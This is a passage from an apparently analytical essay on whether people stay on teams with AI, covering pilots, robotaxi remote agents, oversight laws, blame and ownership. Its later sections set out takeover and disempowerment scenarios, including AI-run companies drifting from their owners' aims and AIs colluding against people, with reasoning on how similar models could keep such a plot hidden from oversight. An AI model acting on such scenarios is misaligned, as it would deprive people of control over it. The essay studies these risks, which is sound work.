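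$$10^8 \times 10^{-6} = 100 \text{ with one pilot}, \qquad 10^8 \times 10^{-12} = 0.0001 \text{ with two}$$

The second pilot prevents almost all of these cases, leaving very few for a third to prevent. Bad food or a loss of cabin pressure could disable both pilots at once, so a third pilot's real benefit is larger than this, but still far smaller than the second's.

The unions treat the study, which EASA commissioned, as a vindication. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, told the UN's aviation agency that automation should help two pilots and can't make up for a missing one. In *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical*, ALPA accuses supporters of single-pilot flight of risking safety to save money. The unions are also protecting jobs, and they were wrong to insist on a third pilot, but this time the study supports them.

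Airbus accepted the findings. According to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), Airbus said pilots would "remain at the heart of operations", and EASA didn't foresee single-pilot flights in the next decade. The companies also have less reason to push for smaller crews than they did in 1980, because Rutten and colleagues expect eMCO to save little or no money unless regulators also relax the limits on pilots' working hours.

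People still sit in the cockpit, but no longer because they are needed to handle the plane. FLYER describes an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed by itself while two pilots held their hands over the controls.

### Driverless cars and their remote staff

Companies that develop driverless cars usually start with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel and takes over when the software makes a mistake. In 2020, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a service to the public in Phoenix without safety drivers. Companies seem to repeat this sequence in new places, since Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) notes that Munich's first robotaxis won't yet drive themselves.

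Waymo still employs people to advise its cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 were on duty in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars. When the software detects an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to whichever agent is free. The agents don't watch the traffic for problems themselves. An agent might suggest a path around an obstacle, but the software can reject the suggestion.

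Seventy people on duty around the clock work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's cars gave about 400,000 rides a week at the time, so each ride took an average of at most 1.8 minutes of agent time, including time spent waiting for requests. The cars drove four million miles a week. Human drivers averaging 15 miles an hour would have needed about 267,000 hours to drive that far, and the agents worked roughly 4% as many. This figure excludes mechanics, cleaners and other support staff, who outnumber the agents.

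Senator Ed Markey asked seven of the companies how often these requests occur, and his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven refused to answer. In its letter to his office, Waymo revealed only that requests per mile had fallen materially and that the software resolves the vast majority of them before an agent replies. Motional, another developer, wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for 6%, but this change in share doesn't show that the total has fallen.

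The number of agents per car is therefore probably falling, but there is no comparable earlier or later count to confirm it. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) repeats a figure of 1.5 workers per car for Cruise, a former rival of Waymo. That figure probably covers a wider group of staff across all shifts, so it isn't a useful starting point for measuring a trend.

The total number of agents could rise even if each car needs less help. Waymo had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). At the February ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. If each car needed half as much help, the fleet would still need more than 230 agents, over three times as many as in February.

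### What the remote staff contribute

The agents pass the removal test, mainly because they keep the service moving. Waymo's cars can pull over if they lose contact with the agents, so the fleet could operate without them, but more cars would be stuck in the road until somebody came to fetch them. Waymo also has a US-based team that deals with the police, passengers and tow trucks after a collision.

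There is less evidence that the agents prevent crashes. Waymo says the software handles everything that requires a quick reaction, and that the agents aren't there to avoid collisions. Agents can also introduce errors. Markey's report describes a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after an agent had given the car wrong information. Waymo could test whether agents improve safety on balance by withholding their advice from a random share of requests and comparing the outcomes.

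Waymo told the senator that over 127 million miles its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. By August 2026, according to Carscoops, the company was claiming 16 times fewer serious crashes (about 94% fewer). These are the company's own comparisons, and Perez (2026), in *What experts say about LA’s autonomous cars and their safety record*, notes that the improving record comes with caveats. One is that deaths are too rare to compare well, because 127 million miles of human driving would lead to only one or two at the average US rate. Still, a gap this large suggests that a safety driver would have few serious crashes left to prevent.

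Remote staff have the most difficulty when many cars need help at once. Guillaud describes two large stoppages in San Francisco, one during a power cut in December and the other on 4 July, when fireworks and traffic jams disrupted the cars and many ran out of battery. If 700 cars each needed 30 seconds of an agent's attention, 70 agents would take five minutes to answer them all, assuming every agent was free and trained for the task. A company that wants to avoid such queues has to staff for its worst day, so the number of agents may fall more slowly than the average number of requests.

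### Why planes kept two people and cars kept none

In both aircraft and cars, people lost tasks one at a time and moved from operating the machine to supervising it. How far this went depended a lot on what the machine can do when it fails. A car can usually pull over and wait for help, but a plane has to keep flying until it lands, so whoever deals with a failure on a plane must be able to act at once. Waymo can also share one adviser among dozens of cars because most requests can wait a few seconds.

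A taxi driver also adds more to the fare than a third pilot did. The pilot added about a dollar to each fare in the example above, but a driver who earns $20 an hour adds $10 to a half-hour ride. Serious car crashes are also common enough that a company can show an improvement within a few years, whereas an airline can't easily show that one pilot is as safe as two.

Public trust depends on more than the safety record. After the July stoppage, San Francisco's mayor urged Congress to regulate driverless cars, even though Waymo reports a low crash rate. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) has announced a bill that would set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff. Rules like these could slow the removal of those staff, as the weight rule did for flight engineers, although the announcement doesn't mention a minimum number of staff.

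Whether aviation stopped shedding crew part-way also depends on whether one counts crew per plane or pilot time per passenger-mile. A DC-3 of the 1930s had two pilots and carried 21 passengers at about 200 miles an hour, or 4,200 passenger-miles per hour of flight. A modern jet, also with two pilots, carries 300 passengers at 550 miles an hour, or 165,000 passenger-miles per hour. The pilot time needed per passenger-mile has therefore fallen by about 97%. Pilots kept their jobs in large numbers because people fly far more than they used to.

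### When a machine can also supervise

These cases may overstate how long people will stay on teams with more general AI. Autopilots and driving software are narrow. They could take over a particular task but couldn't judge how well someone else was doing theirs, which left supervision to people. An AI that can supervise would take that job too. Anthropic's engineers, for example, moved from writing code to directing and checking it, and the company has already given part of the checking to another AI.

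The same thing could happen in a cockpit. Rutten and colleagues point out that a copilot can notice closing eyes, sweating or illogical actions and ask the other pilot about them. The sensors they reviewed are worse at this. An AI that could watch, listen and talk might do it as well as a copilot, though it would have to meet the same strict standard. Remote agents for cars look easier to replace, because much of their work is interpreting a scene and suggesting a path. To reduce the need for their help, Motional already uses plans reviewed by its agents as training data.

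Aviation also changed slowly for reasons that don't apply to software. Cockpit crews usually shrank when airlines bought a new type of plane, and planes fly for decades. A company can replace an AI model in a day, so a transition that took 30 years in the cockpit could be much quicker in an office.

But a second AI may be a poorer backup than a second pilot, because similar models can fail in the same situations. In the calculation above, the second pilot left only one failure in a million uncovered because the two pilots fell ill independently. A supervising AI that fails in one of every ten cases in which the first AI fails would leave 100,000 in a million uncovered. A person who makes more mistakes than either AI could still be worth keeping if they made them in different situations, at least until developers could build a second AI that didn't fail in the same situations as the first.

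## Why people may be kept after they stop improving the work

The third pilot on United's 737s kept a seat for 13 years without an essential task. People on teams with AI could likewise stay after they stop improving the results. A law might require them, they might own the business, or customers might want them there. A company might also need somebody to take the blame, or a government might refuse to let software make the decision. These reasons differ in how many people they protect and how easily they could disappear.

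### Oversight laws and licensed signatures

The European Union's AI Act is probably the best-known law that requires people to oversee AI. Its Article 14 covers systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. Developers must build each system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

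Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. Most high-risk systems originally had to comply by 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

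Even then, Article 14 will mostly require that oversight be possible. It doesn't set a minimum share of decisions that a person must read, so one employee could be responsible for thousands a day. It is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a list. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Like the two-pilot rule, this requires the same number of people however accurate the machine becomes.

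Courts can also treat a decision as automated even when a person signs it. EU data protection law restricts important decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the German credit bureau SCHUFA could be making such a decision when it calculated a score, if lenders relied heavily on that score. A lender can't avoid the restriction simply by having an employee sign whatever the score implies. But a loan officer who often overrules the score influences decisions even if the changes make lending worse, so a law can preserve people's influence without making them useful.

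Licensing rules protect people in medicine and law more directly. In US federal courts, lawyers must sign their filings to certify that they have made reasonable inquiries. In 2023 a judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. A lawyer who checks the citations improves the work as long as the AI makes such mistakes, but the court will still require a lawyer's signature if the AI stops making them.

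Some regulators have started to relax licensing rules. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without needing a clinician to interpret them. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for common drugs, and doctors review only the early cases in each drug class.

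A regulator can also keep requiring licensed professionals but let each one cover much more work. In 2025 the body that regulates solicitors in England and Wales authorised Garfield AI, a firm that uses software to pursue unpaid debts through the small claims courts. Named solicitors are still accountable for what the software produces. But if a few solicitors can be accountable for thousands of claims, the requirement protects very few jobs.

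### Someone to take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and, months earlier, had cut the crew from two operators to one. Prosecutors decided the company wasn't criminally liable, but they charged the remaining operator, Rafaela Vasquez,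 who had been looking at a phone. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Vasquez did neglect the job and was partly to blame. But Uber had designed a job that people do badly, spending hours watching a machine that seldom needs help, and Vasquez was the only person who faced criminal charges.

The writer Cory Doctorow calls people in a similar position "reverse centaurs", because the machine directs the person. *centaur / reverse centaur* (2026) traces the phrase to a September 2021 article in *PLOS One*, and Doctorow's use of it to April 2022. The *PLOS One* article was about low-paid workers who do whatever is too hard to automate, such as taxi drivers who take instructions from software. These drivers have little control, but they are contributing members because the taxi can't run without them.

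Doctorow's hospital example is closer to nominal membership. In a 2025 lecture, he imagined a hospital that dismisses nine of its ten radiologists and tells the last one to approve the AI's readings. If the AI misses a tumour, the radiologist who signed takes the blame. Suppose each of the ten used to read 50 scans in an eight-hour day, which allowed just under ten minutes per scan. The remaining radiologist would have 500 scans and less than a minute for each, so the hospital would be paying largely for the signature.

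Whether a reviewer's signature is worth a salary depends on who pays for mistakes. A radiologist can't cover the damages for many missed tumours, so the money usually comes from the hospital or an insurer. If the AI alone leads to fewer claims than the AI with a hurried reviewer, an insurer has no reason to want a person involved. The company behind IDx-DR carries malpractice insurance for its software, and Waymo has no driver to blame when one of its cars crashes.

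An EU directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 also makes it easier to claim against software makers. It treats software as a product, so people injured by a defect can seek compensation without proving negligence. Makers may still prefer contracts that leave a customer's employee responsible for checking every output. Liability therefore seems a fairly weak reason to keep people where AI is reliable and insurable, and a stronger one where its rare failures are too large or unpredictable to insure.

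### Ownership

An AI system can't currently own a company, so people have to hold the shares, directly or through funds and other companies. Delaware, where most of the largest US companies are registered, also requires every director to be human, and Britain requires every company to have at least one human director. People would therefore still appoint the board and receive the profits of a company in which AI did all the work.

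Patent law has a similar effect. In 2022 a US appeals court ruled against the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who had named an AI system as the inventor on two patent applications. To patent a drug that an AI designed, a company needs a person who contributed enough to count as an inventor. The company therefore has a reason to keep a chemist involved even if the AI would have found an equally good drug alone.

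Ownership may outlast the other ties, because the people who benefit from it also have a lot of influence over the law. But ownership does little to keep people on teams. Someone with a pension in an index fund may own a small part of thousands of companies and have no effect on how any of them makes its products. Directors have more influence, but one person can sit on several boards and approve whatever the AI recommends. If companies whose directors intervene earn lower returns, shareholders will want directors to intervene less.

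There may also be ways around the law. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that a person could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that made it follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. Lawmakers could let AI systems own property outright, but owners and voters would have reasons to object.

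### Customers and players who want a person

Correspondence chess players keep playing even though engines choose most of their moves and almost every game is a draw. They play because they enjoy it, so nobody would gain by replacing them with a program. But their federation had trouble filling its latest world championship final, which suggests that people can lose interest when they have little effect on the result.

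In business, customers have to want a person enough to pay for one. The payments company Klarna announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that Klarna would recruit people again so that customers could always speak to a human. He also admitted that cutting costs had lowered the quality of the service. The new staff may therefore have been improving the work as well as satisfying customers who preferred a human, and the example doesn't show how many people Klarna would keep if the AI were just as good.

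If customers value human company for its own sake, a person can pass the removal test without correcting anything the AI does, because customers would find the service worse without that person. This reason for keeping someone is strongest when customers can see who is serving them, and it is weak for somebody who checks invoices in a back office.

The appearance of a person can also satisfy people who prefer to deal with a human. The psychologists Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak reported in 2024 that an AI's replies made people feel more heard than another person's did, but that people felt less heard if they learned a reply came from an AI. A company could take advantage of this by having an employee sign messages that an AI wrote. Rules requiring companies to disclose their use of AI would make that harder.

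People may also prefer human service but not enough to pay for it. Suppose an appointment costs $60 with a doctor and $3 with an AI that gives equally good advice. A patient who would pay an extra $20 to see a person will still choose the AI, because the doctor costs $57 more. As AI gets cheaper, that difference approaches the full $60. Human service might then survive mainly as a luxury, although more people could afford it if AI made them richer.

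### Military command

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. China's account, quoted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), was more general and called for AI to stay "always under human control".

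Bessent described the agreement in two ways. In an interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions". The first version could require a person to approve every target, while the second would allow a general to order an attack and leave software to choose all the targets. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

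An earlier agreement was much narrower. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024).

The case for leaving a decision to a human is strongest for nuclear weapons, because one mistake could be catastrophic. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles and correctly reported a false alarm. Someone who prevents one such error in a whole career contributes to the team, even if they appear to add nothing in every ordinary test.

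But a person needs time to be useful. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), experts from both countries warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a cyber operation, the targeted government might have only minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked.

Air defence crews already have less time than that. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen on board. People made the decision to fire, but they had little chance to find out that the machine was wrong.

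Large numbers of weapons create the same problem. An operator who spent ten seconds on each of 1,000 targets would need almost three hours. An army under attack would be tempted to shorten the check to a second, or to let one approval cover the whole group. Either would satisfy a loose rule about human involvement, but the operator would be a member of the team in name only.

### Could people and AI become permanently dependent on each other?

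The ties described so far all depend on people choosing to maintain them. Mutual dependence might be harder to undo. In 2025 the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed that humans and AI could one day form a single "evolutionary individual", a unit whose parts reproduce together so that natural selection acts on the whole. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, compares this to the ancient union of two microbes that led to complex cells.

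Selection could act on pairs of humans and AIs only if the pairs differed, some left more descendants than others, and the descendants resembled them. Children already inherit their parents' genes. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggested that they could also receive AI devices carrying algorithms copied from their parents' devices. Combinations of genes and algorithms that helped families have more surviving children would then spread. Over many generations, humans and AIs could come to rely on each other.

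Passing an AI from parent to child seems much too slow to hold hybrid teams together. A human generation takes about 25 years, so if developers release a better model every six months, they will replace the AI about 50 times before the child who inherited it has children. A family would also have little reason to pass down its old AI when everyone could use a better one. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, accepts that current language models broadly fit a different description, in which retraining improves a shared system that doesn't reproduce. Such a system can influence human evolution, but it doesn't create families of human-AI pairs.

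Businesses could change faster. Rainey imagines a company that stores all its routines, knowledge and decision-making methods in AI. The company could copy that AI to a new site, which would recruit its own staff and resemble the original. Competition would favour the companies that copied themselves most successfully, and Rainey expects these companies to select people who comply with the AI's routines. But if a company that recruits nobody can copy itself more cheaply, the same competition will favour shedding people.

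Brain implants are a more direct way to join people to AI. Elon Musk has presented Neuralink, which he co-founded in 2016, partly as a way for people to keep up with AI. Its implant has allowed paralysed people to control a computer cursor by thinking. Helping patients in this way is augmentation. For a team to last, the implant would also have to give the AI something it couldn't get more easily elsewhere.

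The biological part of such a pair would be slow. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits of information a second, roughly the rate of a fast typist producing two words a second. They doubt that an implant would raise this much, because the limit lies in the brain. At the same five bits per word, an AI that writes 100 words a second produces 500 bits. The person's share of the pair's output is then

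$$\frac{10}{10 + 500} \approx 2\%$$

With 1,000 copies of the AI, the person's share falls to 0.002%. Adding computing power would keep reducing it, even if the implant worked perfectly.

A small share of the output can still be essential, as with mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in human cells. They descend from bacteria that moved into another cell more than a billion years ago, and they have kept only 37 genes, compared with about 20,000 protein-coding genes in the nucleus. Rainey warns that people could end up in the same position, essential to the whole but subordinate to the AI.

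Mitochondria have lasted because they are useful, and a cell that can manage without them may lose them. In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and colleagues described a microbe with no mitochondria, found in the gut of a chinchilla. It gets its energy in other ways. Its ancestors also seem to have acquired bacterial genes that took over another essential job, assembling the iron-sulphur clusters that many proteins need. Once the cell had a substitute, it could shed a partner it had kept for a very long time. Engineers can look for substitutes for people deliberately, so they should find them much faster than evolution found substitutes for mitochondria.

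AI depends on people today to build the chips, run the power stations and repair the data centres. This makes people necessary to the economy that supports AI, but not to each team that uses it, and better robots would weaken the dependence. People's dependence on AI may last longer, because they forget how to do the work they hand over. That is a strong reason for them to keep the AI, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to keep them on the team.

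### When rivals do without the rule

Older rules and labour agreements have kept people in jobs for a long time after machines made them unnecessary:

| Requirement | Place | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Someone walks ahead of a self-propelled road vehicle | Britain | 1865 to 1896 |
| A fireman rides on diesel locomotives, which have no fire to tend | US railroads | From 1937; in 1963 arbitrators let railroads remove most of those on freight and yard engines |
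| An attendant pumps the petrol | Oregon | 1951 to 2023, with earlier exceptions in rural areas |
| An attendant pumps the petrol | New Jersey | Since 1949 |

People remember these cases because the rules lasted, so they are weak evidence of how long a typical rule survives, but they do suggest what helps a rule last. New Jersey's filling stations all have to obey the same law, and most drivers there can't conveniently fill up in another state. The attendant also adds very little to the price. American railroads, by contrast, competed with trucks, which didn't carry a fireman, and the cost was large enough that the companies fought over it for years.

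By this reasoning, a court's rule that a lawyer must sign filings should last fairly well, because nobody can take the case to another court that accepts filings from an AI alone. Similar rules for software companies are easier to avoid, because customers can buy from a country without them, unless their own government also applies the rules to imports, as the EU's AI Act does for AI systems.

A rule can also survive while it covers less and less of the economy. Suppose two groups of companies start at the same size. Those that have to keep people in every decision grow by 3% a year, and those without the rule grow by 10%. After 20 years the first group's share of the total is

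$$\frac{1.03^{20}}{1.03^{20} + 1.10^{20}} \approx 21\%$$

After 50 years it is below 4%, though nobody has repealed or broken the rule. The growth rates are invented, and a smaller gap between them would make the decline much slower.

The postponement of Article 14 is only weak evidence that such pressure is already having an effect. According to Danish Standards, the official reason was to give companies the technical standards and guidance they needed before the duties began. If lawmakers postpone it again once those are ready, that would be stronger evidence, especially if foreign companies are doing better without human reviewers.

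Military rules that require human approval are under the most pressure, since no higher authority can force both sides to obey, and the side that waits for a person may lose. Arms treaties have lasted longer when each country could check on the other, for example by counting missile silos from satellites, but a satellite can't show whether an officer considered a target or just pressed a button. The United States and China could each keep tamper-proof records of who approved an attack and how long they took, but each would have to let the other inspect records that reveal a great deal about how its forces fight.

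## What the end of hybrid teams would do to the line between humans and AIs

Rules, ownership and customers' preferences may keep some people on hybrid teams, but they seem unlikely to keep most of them. If people leave, they could lose their jobs, and the line between humans and AIs, which hybrid teams blur, may become clear again.

The argument for this has four steps:

1. There are many AIs, none of them dominates, and most work in hybrid teams. The people and AIs on a team both gain when it beats other teams, so their interests cut across the line.
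2. As AI improves, teams that shed their people beat teams that keep them.
3. The AI-run organisations that remain don't need people's work.
4. Nothing then ties the AIs to people, so the main line runs between humans and AIs again.

Step 1 is weak if it is about what AIs want. A lawyer gains when the firm wins cases, because the firm pays the lawyer. The AI that helped gets nothing, and the opposing firm may be using a copy of the same model. The step is stronger if it is about organisations. A firm that needs lawyers has to pay them and keep them reasonably content, so the lawyers benefit from its success. The question is then whether organisations will still have a reason to look after people, which doesn't depend on AIs having any loyalties.

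The evidence for step 2 is good in fast chess but much thinner in office work, where hardly anyone has compared a team with the same AI working alone. Two published scenarios assume that it holds widely and describe what might follow.

### Companies that run without people

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells a story that begins with management software that analyses a company's cash flow and working relationships. Managers soon let it do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities trade more and more with one another, until together they can operate without anything from outside. Critch calls this group the production web. Within a few years, software and robots replace the workers at most of these companies, and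 the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

People benefit from this at first because goods become very cheap. That also makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. Regulators can't follow the companies' payments, and even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, nobody can stop the companies, which gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

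In another version of the story, the software replaces engineers before managers, with the same outcome. Critch compares this to a group that keeps walking to a restaurant even if one member wanders off. A law protecting managers' jobs would change the order of events but not the result if companies still had to automate to compete.

The story assumes that the most efficient companies always win. A reviewer on the forum where Critch published it objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers may turn against automation. Both could delay the process considerably, but they would have to hold back nearly every company to stop it, because any exception could grow at the others' expense.

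Critch also assumes that the companies' aims drift away from what their owners want, which competition alone doesn't explain. A company could automate just as fast, trade in the same web and still pay its profits to its shareholders. In the story, the companies' real aims lie in large, opaque networks that developers trained to produce good business results. If developers could inspect and correct those aims, people might lose every job in the production web and still control it. So step 4 follows from step 3 only if the AIs also have the wrong aims or the owners lose control in some other way.

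### Institutions that no longer need people's work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes another way for people to lose control. Institutions serve people partly because people steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work. This need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.

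Governments that live mainly on oil revenue partly show what happens when a government needs its people less. They depend less on taxpayers and can keep power by paying the army and the elite. AI could have the same effect. If people's work provides 80% of a government's revenue, a general strike would cost it most of its income. If AI-run companies later provide 95%, the same strike would cost it at most 5%. People could still vote, but they would have much less to bargain with if the government ignored the result.

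In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and many people can't afford necessities. This can happen without any AI plotting against anyone, because managers, officials and customers each choose AI when it is cheaper or better, and those who refuse fall behind those who adopt it.

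Taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would prevent poverty, but it would make people rely on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to get around a limit the more it costs them.

This scenario assumes that AI becomes the better choice in almost every role and that anyone who holds back from using it loses out to rivals. It also assumes that AIs mostly serve the institutions that use them, even when this is bad for people. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats this outcome as the default, even if developers learn to make AIs follow their users' wishes.

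Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios because the people in them hardly resist. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest but expect AI surveillance to suppress it. Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled and may be better at organising.

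That makes a quiet transition unlikely. It is weaker evidence that resistance would succeed, because the machine-breakers did little to slow the spread of machines in the long run. Resistance could still change the outcome in some countries, since governments differ in how much they protect workers and how tightly they control companies.

### Owners and everyone else

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappear, the income goes to the companies' owners, who are people. They don't have to stay on the team to compete, because they can let AIs run a business unsupervised and still collect the profits. Davidson guesses that if developers can make AIs do what people intend, a few people are about ten times as likely to end up with nearly all power as all humans are to lose it.

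The new line would separate owners and their AIs from everyone else. Suppose 100 people share wages of 60 equally, and ten of them also own all the companies and share profits of 40. Each of the other 90 receives 0.6. Then AI takes over all the work, and output grows tenfold to 1,000, all of it profit. If the government taxes half of this and shares the money equally, each person gets 5 from the tax. The 90 are about eight times as rich as before, but the tax is their only income. If the owners persuade the government to cut it, the 90 can't strike in response because they no longer have jobs.

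To reduce this dependence, Davidson suggests that the government give everyone a sum from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. All 100 people would then be owners, and the government wouldn't have to redistribute income every year.

Kulveit replied in the comments that property rights still depend on a government willing to enforce them, and that people can keep formal power but lose actual control. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in the tax rates or how the money is spent. Ministers could end up like him if AIs served the state as an institution and ministers only signed what the AIs had prepared. If the AIs instead served one president personally, a human would stay in charge, but the country would become a dictatorship.

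Another commenter replied that English kings did notice they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war with Parliament and was beheaded, and James II lost the throne in a revolution. This weakens the comparison, because it suggests that powerful people fight when they see they are losing power. It doesn't refute Kulveit's main point, since later kings gave up most of their remaining power without a war.

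Kulveit and colleagues cite a different case, which comes from the researcher Beren Millidge. English landowners were in a very strong position when the Industrial Revolution began, but they still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning most of today's wealth may therefore not be enough to keep power when new kinds of business grow very quickly. But because the entrepreneurs were human owners themselves, the case doesn't show that owners would lose power to AIs.

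A commenter defending the paper added that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Others replied that such restrictions apply to AIs at least as strongly. The restrictions would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest, the outcome Davidson predicts.

The line among people may not follow ownership exactly. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of AI companies' owners, employees and suppliers, opposed by people who have lost jobs or independence to AI. Similarly, in one version of the production web, some people ask their governments to close it down, and the governments find they would have to fight a civil war against both the companies and the people who depend on them.

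### Whether the AIs would be on one side

AIs could keep competing with each other after people leave their teams. In a faster version of Critch's story, three AI-run organisations cover the planet with factories. They avoid war by dividing the Earth into three sectors, and each then fortifies its sector against the other two.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues instead that AIs with different aims would still join forces against people. It challenges a proposal to protect people by using the differences between AIs, for example by having one AI supervise another.

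Rivals have cooperated in this way before. European powers divided most of Africa among themselves in the late nineteenth century, even though they were rivals and several of them went to war with each other in 1914. They found it easier to bargain with one another than to treat Africans as equal parties. AIs might do the same if they could check each other's promises and thought people had little to offer.

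People could offer something, though, such as money or legal rights, to any AI that reported a plot. Suppose ten AI-run groups are involved and each independently has a 10% chance of informing. The chance that none of them does is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$$

If all ten use copies of the same model and always make the same decision, the chance is 90%. An alliance against people is therefore easier to keep secret when the AIs are very similar. Variety among AIs offers some protection, but only while people can understand a warning and have the power to act on it.

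People can also lose without any alliance among the AIs. The companies in the production web compete throughout the story, and people run short of water because none of the companies depends on them. The line between humans and AIs would return in a weaker sense, since people would depend on AI-run organisations that didn't depend on them, but neither side would fight as a group. This version of step 4 is easier to defend than one where the AIs unite, though it still requires that owners or governments fail to control the organisations.

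### Nominal members with a veto

Someone who adds nothing to a team's work may still be able to stop it. A company director who has approved an AI's last thousand decisions can refuse the next one. If enough nominal members kept this veto, AI-run organisations would have to take people's wishes into account even when the organisations didn't need human work.

A veto can survive in law long after anyone could safely use it. No British monarch has refused consent to a bill passed by Parliament since Queen Anne did so in 1708. The power still exists, but a king who used it against the government's wishes would cause a constitutional crisis and might lose the throne.

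A veto is useful only if its holder can tell when to use it and can accept the consequences. The board members in Critch's story don't know when to use theirs, because they can't tell whose interests their companies serve. The governments can't accept the consequences of closing the companies, which would mean civil war.

Holders also need some discretion. In another story, Critch describes two countries that each use AI to watch for an attack. Officers monitor the system but have public orders to retaliate against any attack it reports, so a malfunction starts a catastrophic war, just as it would have without the officers. Stanislav Petrov, by contrast, could use his own judgement in 1983.

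A veto becomes harder to use as people come to rely on the AI. A city can easily switch off software that plans one bus route, but switching off an AI that runs the water supply is much harder unless the city has kept manual controls and staff who can use them. In an ordinary year those staff might look like nominal members, because the water would be just as clean without them, but they make the city's threat to switch off the AI believable.

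### Five short hybrid periods in a row

The line wouldn't blur and return everywhere at once, because fields enter and leave their hybrid periods at different times. Suppose five fields each have a hybrid period of four years, and the periods start three years apart. With *n* fields, a duration of *d* years and a gap of *g* years between starts, the time from the first start to the last end is

$$T = d + (n-1)\,g = 4 + 4 \times 3 = 16$$

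As long as *g* is no larger than *d*, at least one field is hybrid at every point in the 16 years, though no single field is hybrid for more than four years.

| Years since the first hybrid period began | Fields where people still lead | Hybrid fields | Fields where AI works as well alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

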